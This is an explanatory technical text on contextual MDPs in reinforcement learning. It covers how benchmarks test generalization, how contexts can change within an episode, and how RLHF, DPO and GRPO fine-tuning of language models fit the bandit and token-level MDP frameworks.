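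*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), on a competition that used Procgen, calls it a significant flaw that Atari doesn't require meaningful generalization. Cobbe and colleagues showed why by imitating the Atari setup inside Procgen. Their agents played the same sequence of levels in every episode, moving to the next level whenever they finished one. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly chosen sequences showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

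Atari fits the model much better if the contexts are variations of a single game. Some Atari games have built-in modes that change the rules or the appearance, and Pong with a frozen paddle is also a variation. An agent can train on one variation and be tested on another.

### Worlds with much variety in one episode

NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, and a player who survives explores dozens of its levels. A seed can fix the whole dungeon at the start, so NetHack satisfies the definition of a contextual MDP. However, the number of contexts is a poor measure of the variety an agent experiences in training, because that variety also depends on how well the agent plays. An agent that explores 30 levels per episode sees 6,000 levels across 200 seeds, while one that always dies on the first level sees 200.

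Treating each dungeon level as a separate context doesn't solve this. The player changes level by taking the stairs, and in a contextual MDP no action may change the context. The player's health and equipment also carry over, so success on one level depends on what happened on earlier ones.

According to Kirk and colleagues, researchers usually train on all NetHack seeds except a held-out set. This rules out memorizing the test dungeons but is otherwise a weak test of generalization. Training on a single level would be a much stricter test, but Kirk and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect an ordinary agent to pass, because during testing the agent would meet monsters and objects it had never seen.

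XLand, a collection of 3D worlds and games from DeepMind, fits the model better than NetHack does. Kirk and colleagues list it as combining random generation with adjustable factors, and its contexts can change the starting state, the dynamics, the appearance and the reward. But XLand can also include other players, who add variety during an episode. Their behaviour can be included in the transition probabilities if it follows fixed rules. If they are learning too, the same world and goal can become a different decision problem later in training.

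### Tasks with different states or actions

All members of a contextual MDP share the same states and actions. Many collections of tasks don't, such as a set of robots with different numbers of joints. NASimJax has this problem because each action targets a particular computer. Simon and colleagues give the number of actions as

$$|A| = N_h \times \big(\text{scans} + \text{operating systems} \times (\text{services} + \text{processes})\big),$$

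where $N_h$ is the number of computers, and only vulnerable services and processes count. With four scans, two operating systems, three services and two processes, there are 14 actions per computer. A network of 16 computers then has 224 actions and one of 40 has 560, so a policy with 224 outputs can't control the larger network. NASimJax therefore fixes the total number of computers in each experiment. The number that the attacker can reach still varies, which gives the agent problems of different effective sizes.

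A more general solution is to give every task the largest set of actions and make the unused ones do nothing. Procgen does something similar. All its games have 15 actions, but Keshari found that only 4 to 11 have distinct effects in any one game. The 16 games could therefore formally be contexts of a single contextual MDP. However, the same action might fire a weapon in one game and do nothing in another, so an agent would need some other similarity between the games to transfer what it had learned.

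The table compares these benchmarks, along with CARL, the library of control tasks with adjustable physical features.

| Benchmark | Context | Useful structure | What the agent sees of it | Training and test contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | Level seed | None | The game image, not the seed | 200 or 500 seeds, then the full distribution |
| Super Mario Bros. (Arimura and colleagues) | Generated level | Coin and enemy counts, used only to filter test levels | The game, not the level's label | 100 to 50,000 levels, then 1,000 others |
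| NASimJax | Computer network | Adjustable densities | Only what its scans reveal | Seeds and densities chosen by the researcher |
| Distracting Control Suite | Colours and camera angle | Partly numerical | Its effects on the image | Often one context, then many |
| CARL | Physical features, such as gravity | Numerical | Chosen by the researcher | Values chosen by the researcher |
| Generalist robot policies (Korniak and colleagues) | Instruction and scene | Related instructions, objects and scenes | The instruction and the robot's observations | A finite set of tasks, then a separate distribution |
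| Atari | Practically one per game | None, unless game modes vary | Not applicable | The same game for both |
| NetHack | Dungeon seed | None | The parts it explores | Most seeds, then held-out ones |
| XLand | World, goal and other players | Partly adjustable | The goal and its view of the world | Chosen by the researcher |

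## When the context does not stay fixed

In a contextual MDP, the context cannot change during an episode, but in many real tasks it can. Sometimes the agent has no influence on the change, as when rain starts while a car is on the road. The agent can also cause the change, as when a recommender system makes so many bad recommendations that the user stops paying attention.

### Four models of how the context evolves

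*Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (Ren, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) compares four graphical models. In the first three, the state, the action and the context all affect the next state. The models differ in which variables affect the next context.

| Model | Arrows to the next context | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed context | None, because one context serves the whole episode | $c_{t+1} = c_t$ | The length of a robot's leg |
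| Markov context | From the current context | $P(c_{t+1} \mid c_t)$ | The weather |
| Context that depends on state and action | From the current context, state and action | $P(c_{t+1} \mid c_t, s_t, a_t)$ | Tyre wear |
| General POMDP | No separate context, only a hidden state $x_t$ | $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$ | Worn tyres and a dirty camera |

Each model is a special case of the next. A fixed context is a Markov context that stays the same with probability 1, and any hidden context becomes part of a POMDP's hidden state if we set $x_t = (s_t, c_t)$. Ren and colleagues use the name "contextual MDP" even when the next context depends on the entire past, so readers can't infer from the name alone that the context is fixed.

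### A floor that turns icy

Suppose a robot walks on a floor that is equally likely to start dry or icy. At every step, a dry floor turns icy with probability 0.1, and ice never melts. The robot slips with probability 0.2 on a dry floor and 0.8 on ice. It can't see the ice, so it has to track a belief, the probability that the floor is icy.

If the robot assumes the floor never changes, each slip multiplies the odds of ice by 4 and each firm step divides them by 4. The correct update first accounts for the chance that the floor has just changed, which raises the probability of ice from $b$ to $b + 0.1(1-b)$. The robot then multiplies or divides the odds by 4 as before. The table shows both beliefs over five firm steps followed by six slips.

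| After | Belief in ice, assuming a fixed floor | Belief in ice, allowing for change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| First firm step | 20% | 23.4% |
| Fifth firm step | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| First slip | 0.4% | 38.4% |
| Second slip | 1.5% | 76.3% |
| Third slip | 5.9% | 93.6% |
| Sixth slip | 80% | 99.9% |

After five firm steps, the robot that assumes a fixed floor is far too confident that the floor is dry. It needs six slips in a row to consider ice more likely than not, while the robot that allows for change needs two. After 20 firm steps, the first robot would need 21 slips and the second would still need two. Allowing for change also causes false alarms, because two steps in a row on a dry floor have a 4% chance of both being slips.

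A hidden context also reduces reward more if it can change during an episode. In the three-drug example, an agent that tries L once and then commits loses 0.5 per episode, regardless of the episode's length. If the two contexts instead swap with probability 0.1 before each new step, the best policy is to repeat a drug that worked and switch after a failure. This policy earns an average of 0.5 on the first step and 0.9 on each later one. Over 10 steps that is 8.6 instead of 9.5, and the loss keeps growing with the length of the episode. If the swap probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, what the agent learns at one step helps so little at the next that it should always choose S.

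Ren and colleagues proved that when the context follows a Markov chain, the current state and the correctly updated belief about the context are enough for an optimal policy. With finitely many contexts, the belief is a probability for each context. Their method learns the contexts and the probabilities of moving between them from data, given only an upper limit on the number of contexts. They tested it on a cart that must swing up and balance a pole while its motor switches between normal operation and a fault. The table gives average returns for two kinds of fault.

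| Method | Fault reverses the force | Fault halves the force |
|---|---|---|
| Agent given the true context | 84.5 | 86.9 |
| Ren and colleagues' agent, using its belief | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| GPMM, which assumes a fixed context | 3.5 | 49.6 |
| Recurrent network | −0.2 | 67.0 |

GPMM can revise its estimate of the context during an episode, but it did so too slowly, and the estimate was often wrong. The recurrent network seems to have learned an average correction instead of a belief about the context, and an average correction is useless when the two contexts require opposite actions. With the halved force, Ren and colleagues' method could solve the task after finding only one meaningful context, because the right direction to push is the same in both. These methods also use different models and learning algorithms, so the fixed-context assumption may not explain all of GPMM's poor performance.

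When Murillo-González and Liu's robot detects a change in context, it gives its dynamics model a description of the new situation. This suits terrain that nobody has catalogued, but the robot can't anticipate changes because the method doesn't model how one context leads to another.

### Contexts that depend on the history

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, introduced the dynamic contextual MDP, in which the probability of the next context can depend on everything that has happened in the episode. In their recommendation example, a system asks a user to rate one item at a time. The context is whether the user answers, which depends on a hidden level of engagement $g_t$:

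$$g_{t+1} = \alpha g_t + \beta u_t, \qquad P(\text{answer}) = \frac{e^{\eta g_t}}{1 + e^{\eta g_t}}.$$

Here $u_t$ is 1 if the user likes the item, −1 if they dislike it and 0 if they don't know it. The number $\alpha$ sets how slowly old experiences fade, $\beta$ is the user's sensitivity, and $\eta$ sets how strongly engagement affects answering.

Let $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = \eta = 1$ and $g_0 = 0$. A new user answers with probability 50%. After questions about three items they like, the probability rises to 94%, and one question about an item they dislike then lowers it only to 81%. Asking about the disliked item first would have lowered it to 27%. The effect of a question therefore depends on the earlier questions, and a good policy may ask about popular items early to keep the user answering.

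In general, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length. Tennenholtz and colleagues avoid learning about each history separately by assuming that the past matters only through a discounted sum of features, such as $g_t$. They prove that the state and this sum together form an ordinary MDP with the same optimal return. Their algorithm learns the initially unknown features, and its regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes.

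They tested a practical version, DCZero, on simulated users with tastes taken from MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. Each episode had 300 recommendations. DCZero did better than MuZero, a standard algorithm that plans with a learned model, and its advantage was larger when the past faded slowly. A version of MuZero that saw the last 30 observations did best only at $\alpha = 0.1$, where little besides the latest step matters. At $\alpha = 0.99$, an event 30 steps back still has 74% of its original weight, so a window of 30 misses a lot. But the simulated users followed the same discounted-sum model that DCZero assumes, so the experiment doesn't show whether real viewers behave this way.

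### The argument against static contexts

Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence*, argues that treating the context as a single, unchanging input limits how well agents generalize. He divides contexts into two kinds:

- Allogenic contexts come from the environment, and the agent can't influence them. Examples are gravity, payload weight and the layout of a building. They usually stay constant for long periods and occasionally change abruptly.
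- Autogenic contexts come from the agent's own behaviour or internal condition. Examples are battery charge, worn motors and a goal that the agent's own planner has set. They tend to change gradually within an episode, though more slowly than the agent's observations.

Biedenkapp wants learning methods that distinguish the two kinds and process them on different timescales. He also wants researchers to study contexts other than physics, such as traffic law. A self-driving car may have no general speed limit on a German motorway but has to obey one as soon as it crosses the border.

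The distinction is useful because an agent should plan differently around things it can change, but it doesn't show that the underlying mathematics is inadequate. In the textbook example of a can-collecting robot, the battery runs down as the robot searches, and an ordinary MDP handles this by including the charge in the state. Biedenkapp's proposal is more convincing as advice about designing networks, which may learn better if slow and fast variables have separate pathways. The paper is a research agenda and includes no experiments to test this.

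### Changing the context during training

In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) varied the context within each training episode but kept it fixed in every test. They used three tasks based on the CARL library: CartPole with varying pole length, a two-legged walker with a shifting load, and an image-based car task with a load that shifts from side to side. Each training episode began with one of seven pole lengths or one of three load positions. The context then followed a schedule, such as a sine wave, a random walk or sudden jumps. For comparison, static agents trained with the starting context held fixed.

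All agents used PPO, with 10 training runs per condition for CartPole, 8 for the walker and 5 for the car. The tests covered contexts inside and outside the training range. For CartPole, pole lengths ranged from 0.35 to 0.75 metres in training and from 0.06 to 1.32 metres in testing. The table gives the score at the end of training, averaged over test contexts and then over the middle half of the runs.

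| Training | CartPole | Walker | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, context shown | 429.0 | 31.0 | −85.9 |
| Static, context hidden | 410.0 | 91.9 | 103.6 |
| Best schedule, context shown | 468.2 | 151.4 | −35.2 |
| Best schedule, context hidden | 462.9 | 131.1 | 592.3 |

The best schedule beat static training in every comparison, but Mráz and Biedenkapp chose it using the same test scores, which favours the schedules. The results across all the schedules are more mixed. When the agent could see the context, all ten types of schedule beat static training in CartPole, and all nine did in the walker task. When the context was hidden, nine of the ten CartPole schedules scored between 406 and 437, close to the static agent's 410. Only three of nine schedules beat static training when the context was hidden and the car's load shifted lengthwise instead of sideways.

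Much of the advantage also comes from static agents getting worse late in training. If we compare each agent's best score at any point in training, the gap shrinks in five of the six comparisons in the table. With a hidden context, it falls from 489 to 161 for the car and from 53 to 16 for CartPole.

Mráz and Biedenkapp checked whether agents explored more states when the context changed. In CartPole, agents visited between 6.5% and 6.8% of the possible combinations of position, angle and speeds, with no significant difference between schedules. The researchers conclude that the order in which contexts appear within an episode helps prevent overfitting. The schedules may instead help simply by exposing agents to more context values than the three or seven that static agents see. In CartPole this seems unlikely, because static agents did worse with 61 pole lengths than with three. For the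 car, the experiments don't show which explanation is right.

The results support changing the context as a training technique. Every test used fixed contexts, so the results don't show how well agents perform when the context changes after deployment.

### Other players as contexts

An opponent can be a context if its policy stays the same throughout the episode. Suppose it chooses action $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(b \mid s)$. The agent then faces the transition probabilities

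$$T_\mu(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

so each opponent policy $\mu$ defines one context-MDP. *PECAN* (2023) applies this idea to cooperation. It groups training partners into low, medium and high skill according to how long they have trained, and uses the group as the context. The agent infers a new partner's level from earlier play and adjusts its own policy. This works if the partner's level stays put, but a human partner may improve or adapt to the agent.

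Biedenkapp classifies other agents by whether they react to the learning agent. For a contextual MDP, it matters more whether the rule behind their reactions changes. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent might always play the move that beats the agent's previous one. This opponent reacts to everything the agent does, but if the state includes the agent's previous move, the game is an ordinary MDP and the agent can win every round after the first.

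An opponent that trains a neural network during the match also follows a rule, but an agent would need to know all the network's weights to predict the opponent's next move. The opponent's policy $\mu$ changes in response to the agent's actions, so it can't be a fixed context. If the opponent learns only between episodes, each episode fits the model, but the distribution of contexts keeps shifting as the agent improves. Test results against earlier opponents may then be a poor guide to how the agent will perform against later ones.

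### What fixed contexts make possible

Researchers who study zero-shot transfer usually keep the context fixed, even when they recognize that it could change. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) says a context stays constant "for a certain period", but considers only contexts that last a whole episode. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) also fixes hidden contexts, such as gravity and friction, for each episode. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does the same with tasks.

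Keeping the context fixed during an episode makes it clear what a test holds out. Suppose instead that the context can change, and a robot trained on dry floors and icy floors is tested on a floor that freezes halfway through. The robot has seen both conditions, but not in this sequence. If floors can also thaw, 10 steps allow 1,024 sequences of dry and icy steps, and researchers have to decide which of them count as new.

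They could treat the whole sequence as one context, drawn at the start, as long as the agent can't influence it. But the best policy for each context would then depend on advance knowledge of when the ice will come. That makes it an unattainable standard, as it is when a random seed counts as a context.

The other option is to include the changing context in the state. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that this gives an ordinary MDP whenever the agent sees the context and the next context depends only on the current context, state and action. Standard algorithms then apply, with regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAXK}$ for $X$ contexts and $K$ episodes. The drawback is that dry and icy floors become different states of a single MDP, so no separate variable remains to divide training from testing.

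A compromise is to put the quantities that change in the state and use the fixed quantities that govern the change as the context. For the floor, the context would be the probability of freezing, so researchers could train in buildings where it is below 0.1 and test where it is 0.3. For a robot, it could be the battery's capacity instead of its charge, and for a recommender system, the user's sensitivity $\beta$ instead of their current engagement. This keeps training and test contexts clearly separated, provided that something about the task stays fixed for the whole episode.

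## Language model fine-tuning with the prompt as context

When a language model answers a prompt, the prompt determines which answers are good, and nothing the model writes can change it. A prompt therefore meets the requirement for a context. Developers first train a large language model to predict text and then fine-tune it, often with reinforcement learning. Each episode of this fine-tuning has three steps:

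1. Draw a prompt $x$ from a distribution $\rho$, in practice by picking one from a dataset.
2. Let the model, which is the policy $\pi$, write an answer $y$.
3. Give the answer a reward $r(x, y)$.

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. For tasks without such a check, developers train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its score as the reward. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Either way, the objective is

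$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big],$$

which is the expected return of a contextual MDP with $\rho$ as the context distribution.

### One action or many

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers can treat either the whole answer or each token as an action. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines both versions.

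| | Response level | Token level |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The prompt | The prompt |
| Action | The whole answer | The next token |
| State after an action | None, because the episode ends | The text so far, with the new token added |
| Reward | $r(x, y)$ | Usually $r(x, y)$ after the last token and 0 before it |

If the whole response is treated as one action, fine-tuning is a contextual bandit with a very large number of actions. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) points out that these actions are also correlated, unlike the separate arms of a simple bandit.

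The token-level version is an MDP with deterministic transitions. It can be written as a contextual MDP in which the context is the prompt and the underlying state is the part of the answer written so far. The transitions are the same for every prompt, since a new token always goes at the end of the text, and only the rewards differ.

### Why the two versions agree

Suppose the prompt is "What is 6 × 7?", every answer has two tokens, and only "42" earns a reward of 1. The model begins with "4" half the time, and after "4" it writes "2" 40% of the time.

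At the response level, "42" is a single action with probability $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, so the expected reward is 0.2. At the token level, the expected reward is 0.4 once the model has written "4" and 0 after any other first token. Averaged over the first token, the expected reward is again 0.2.

The two versions also give the same policy gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the expected reward fastest. At the response level, the gradient for one prompt is

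$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1).$$

At the token level, the formula multiplies each token's term by the total reward that comes after it. The only reward comes at the end, so both tokens get the same factor:

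$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x) + r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\big].$$

This is the response-level gradient with the sum written out. Longer answers only add terms. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) likewise rewrites the response-level objective as the return of a token-level MDP.

The argument holds only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first token of a 100-token answer would get only 37% of the credit that the last token gets. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that implementations usually omit discounting so that every token counts as part of the same action.

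The two versions can also differ when the answer includes text the model didn't write. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that uses a search engine. Suppose the search returns one of two results with equal probability, and each requires a different answer. A policy that fixes all its words before the search is right half the time, while one that reads the result first is always right. When the model writes all the text itself, waiting to choose its words has no such advantage.

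### Credit for individual tokens

The two gradients are equal on average, but training has to estimate them from a limited number of answers. Most methods reduce the noise in these estimates by subtracting a baseline from the reward. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better an action was than expected.

At the response level, the natural baseline for the multiplication prompt is the average reward, 0.2. At the token level, a value function gives the expected reward for each partial answer, and a token's advantage is the change in value it causes.

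| Answer | Advantage of the whole answer, given to both tokens | Token-level advantage of "4" | Token-level advantage of the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "42" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "43" | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

When the model answers "43", the response-level update makes "4" less likely, even though "4" was the correct first token. Averaging over other sampled answers corrects this, but it takes more samples. The token-level update credits the "4" and penalizes the "3".

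*Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls the response-level method "coarse credit assignment". The drawback of the token-level method is that the true values are unknown, so PPO trains a second network to estimate them, which takes memory and introduces errors. Lambert describes two popular alternatives, RLOO and GRPO, that avoid this network. They generate several answers to the same prompt, compare their rewards, and give every token in an answer the same advantage.

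Another use of values for partial answers is to decide when a model should stop working on a problem, as *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) does. The bandit version has no partial answers to assign values to.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fine-tuning can push a model towards answers that score well with an imperfect reward model but are bad. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the objective becomes

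$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}$ is here the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the model's answers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. We can find the best policy in three steps:

1. Define a candidate policy
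$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$
where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.
2. Solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.
3. Substitute this into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving
$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

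The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

In the multiplication example, the reference model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At $\beta = 1$, the new probability of the right answer is

$$\frac{0.2\,e}{0.8 + 0.2\,e} \approx 0.40.$$

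| $\beta$ | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 |

With the penalty, an answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Without it, any policy that always gives a highest-scoring answer is optimal, so the objective doesn't distinguish between several right answers. Lambert notes that many developers now turn the penalty off when a program checks the answers. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also omits the penalty, which saves the memory and computation that a reference model would need.

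### Token rewards from comparisons of whole answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the formula in step 2 to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It assumes that people prefer answer $y^w$ to $y^l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels in the difference. The remaining expression contains only the probabilities of the two answers under $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so developers can train $\pi$ directly to predict the comparisons.

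This derivation treats the whole answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, saw a mismatch with standard RLHF, which learns its reward as in a bandit but uses PPO to optimize individual tokens. They derived DPO again in the token-level MDP. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected reward, minus the penalty, that the model can still get from the partial text $s$. If token $a$ turns $s$ into $s'$, the best policy satisfies

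$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

When we add this up over an answer, all the values cancel except the one at the start, so the total is the answer's reward minus $V^*(x)$. In the multiplication example with $\beta = 1$, the left-hand side is about 0.23 for "4" and 0.48 for the "2" after it. The probability of "4" rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and the probability of "2" rises from 0.4 to 0.64. The product of the new probabilities is 0.40, the same as in the response-level calculation.

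Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn the best policy for any token-level reward, as long as each comparison is between two complete answers to the same prompt. They also found signs that DPO assigns credit to the right tokens. In a summary of a post about a job interview, they changed the salary offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management job. Both errors stood out in the log-ratios for individual tokens. The researchers call this evidence qualitative and want larger studies.

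*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) objects that comparisons of whole answers don't model preferences between partial ones. The multiplication example supports part of this. The token "4" gets a score of 0.23, although the reward comes only at the end, because the reference model is more likely to reach "42" once it has written "4". Dividing the same total differently between the two tokens would lead to the same comparisons. So DPO's token scores may be useful for training, but they don't measure which words people liked.

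### Whether rewards for tokens help

Zhong and colleagues argue that the token-level MDP is the better model of RLHF because it can include token-level rewards. With $A$ possible tokens and answers of length $H$, they prove that finding the best answer can take $A^H$ attempts if the learner sees only total rewards. If it also sees a reward for each token, it needs at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,H)}$ attempts, where the rewards are the log-probabilities of a strong model that gives some answer a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$. For 10 tokens, answers of length 6 and $\xi = 2$, the two bounds are a million and 1,000 attempts. The theorem shows how much the extra information in token-level rewards helps, but someone still has to supply that information. It doesn't show that the token-level MDP is a better model when the rewards are the same.

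Their method, RTO, gets token rewards from a model trained with DPO, then runs PPO on those rewards and a score for the whole answer. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model and compared three ways of distributing the token rewards. The table gives win rates in percent on two benchmarks, the first corrected for answer length and the second for style.

| When the model receives the rewards | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
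|---|---|---|
| After each token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| At the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| At the end of the answer | 21.09 | 13.1 |

The total reward is the same in all three cases. In another test, the last reward was adjusted to make the total match an ordinary reward model's score. This version scored 27.52 and 19.2, so most of the benefit seems to come from the timing of the rewards rather than a better total.

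The equality of the two gradients holds for exact averages, so these results don't contradict it. PPO here used estimated values and reduced the weight of later evidence by a factor of 0.95 per token. Evidence from 100 tokens later therefore has about 0.6% of its original weight, and a reward at the end reaches early tokens mainly through the value network. If that network is inaccurate, earlier rewards should help. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) argues the opposite, that the total reward of each answer is enough to train on while still modelling individual tokens. Which method works better probably depends on how the algorithm estimates advantages.

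### Fine-tuning as a batched contextual bandit

*Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (Xie, Hu et al., 2026) starts from the simplest bandit and adds common refinements one at a time. In each round, the baseline takes 32 prompts, generates one answer to each, and uses the reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, directly as the training signal. Only correct answers therefore contribute to the reward part of the update. The update still sums over tokens, so the bandit describes the rewards but not the whole computation.

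They fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MATH, a harder set. The first refinement replaced the raw reward with GRPO's advantage, computed from eight answers, but the model still trained on only one of them. The second increased the number of answers the model trained on to 64. The table shows the share of problems that each model solved on the first try.

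| Model and dataset | Test, before training | Test, baseline | Test, with advantage | Test, with 64 answers | Training, with 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA, GSM8K | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| OLMo, GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA, MATH | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
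| OLMo, MATH | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

On GSM8K, the baseline produced most of the improvement. Some of that improvement probably came from learning the answer format rather than from better arithmetic. Before training, the models solved almost none of the GSM8K problems but up to 22% of the harder problems, which suggests that they were giving GSM8K answers in a form the checker didn't accept.

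Increasing the batch from 32 to 128 prompts, with eight answers to each, changed the test score by −0.02 to 0.05. With a budget of 256 answers per round, 32 prompts with eight answers each scored 0.01 to 0.16 higher than 256 prompts with one answer each. Xie and colleagues could also save computation by reusing the rewards of recent answers to calculate the advantage. Training with one new answer and seven stored ones per prompt went about as well as training with eight new ones.

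They conclude that each refinement barely helps for at least one combination of model and dataset, and that researchers should find out why. This seems right, but the smallest differences may be noise. By the Hoeffding bound, a model's score on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K is accurate only to within about 0.04 with 95% confidence, and its score on the 5,000 in MATH to within about 0.02. Comparing two models on the same problems can be more precise.

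Xie and colleagues also describe test performance as highly predictable from training performance, since the two rise together in the baseline. But the generalization gap was larger with 64 answers than in the baseline in all six cases, and for LLaMA on MATH it rose from 0.17 to 0.40. Extra answers to the same prompts improved performance on new prompts, but much less than on the training prompts.

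### What the contextual MDP adds

In the token-level MDP, the state already includes the prompt, and $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. Calling the prompt a context therefore doesn't change the mathematics when there is only one prompt distribution.

The contextual MDP is useful when the prompts in use differ from those in training. Suppose a developer trains a model on school mathematics and releases it to people who ask about tax law. The model still adds each new token to the end of the text, and the same reward function may still measure the quality of an answer, but the prompt distribution has shifted. The contextual MDP represents this shift by using separate prompt distributions for training and testing.

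The KL formula determines the best answers to each prompt separately. If a policy could treat every prompt independently, $\rho$ would have no effect on the best answers to any prompt that occurs in training, and the training objective would not restrict the answers to any other prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, and its answers to a new prompt depend on how it generalizes.

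The sample size is again the number of contexts. Generating 64 answers to each of GSM8K's 7,473 training prompts gives 478,272 answers but only 7,473 contexts.

Finally, the prompt may be only part of the context. A child and an economist could both ask a model to explain inflation but want different answers. If the prompt doesn't show who is asking, the reward depends on a hidden context, and a model that answers immediately has to compromise, like the agent that chooses drug S in a one-step episode. The model could ask the user first, but then the episode would have more than one turn and the problem would no longer be a bandit.

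## How far fine-tuned language models generalize across prompts and tasks

Developers fine-tune a language model on a limited set of prompts, so researchers can measure its generalization as they would a game-playing agent's, by training on some contexts and testing on others. Much of this work compares reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers.

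### Changing a rule in the prompt

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks whose prompts state a rule. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, training used compass directions, such as "northeast", and the test used relative ones, such as "slightly left". The table gives the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly under the test rule.

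| Task | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every score, although RL's gains in the card game were small.

Chu and colleagues call these tests rule variations and don't use contextual MDPs. In a contextual MDP, the rule is an observed part of the context, and it had only one value in training. A model that reads the rule and one that always counts a king as 10 therefore earn the same training return, just as the policies "move right" and "get the coin" did in CoinRun.

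Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether this explains SFT's failures, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the training prompts always named the moves up, down, left and right, while the test prompts renamed them, for example to the numbers 1 to 4. They also built a fake environment, where the prompt announced the new names but the program accepted only the old ones. A Qwen model trained on answers alone solved none of the puzzles with new names but 93% of those in the fake environment. It had learned to play but ignored the move names in the prompt, which had never changed during training.

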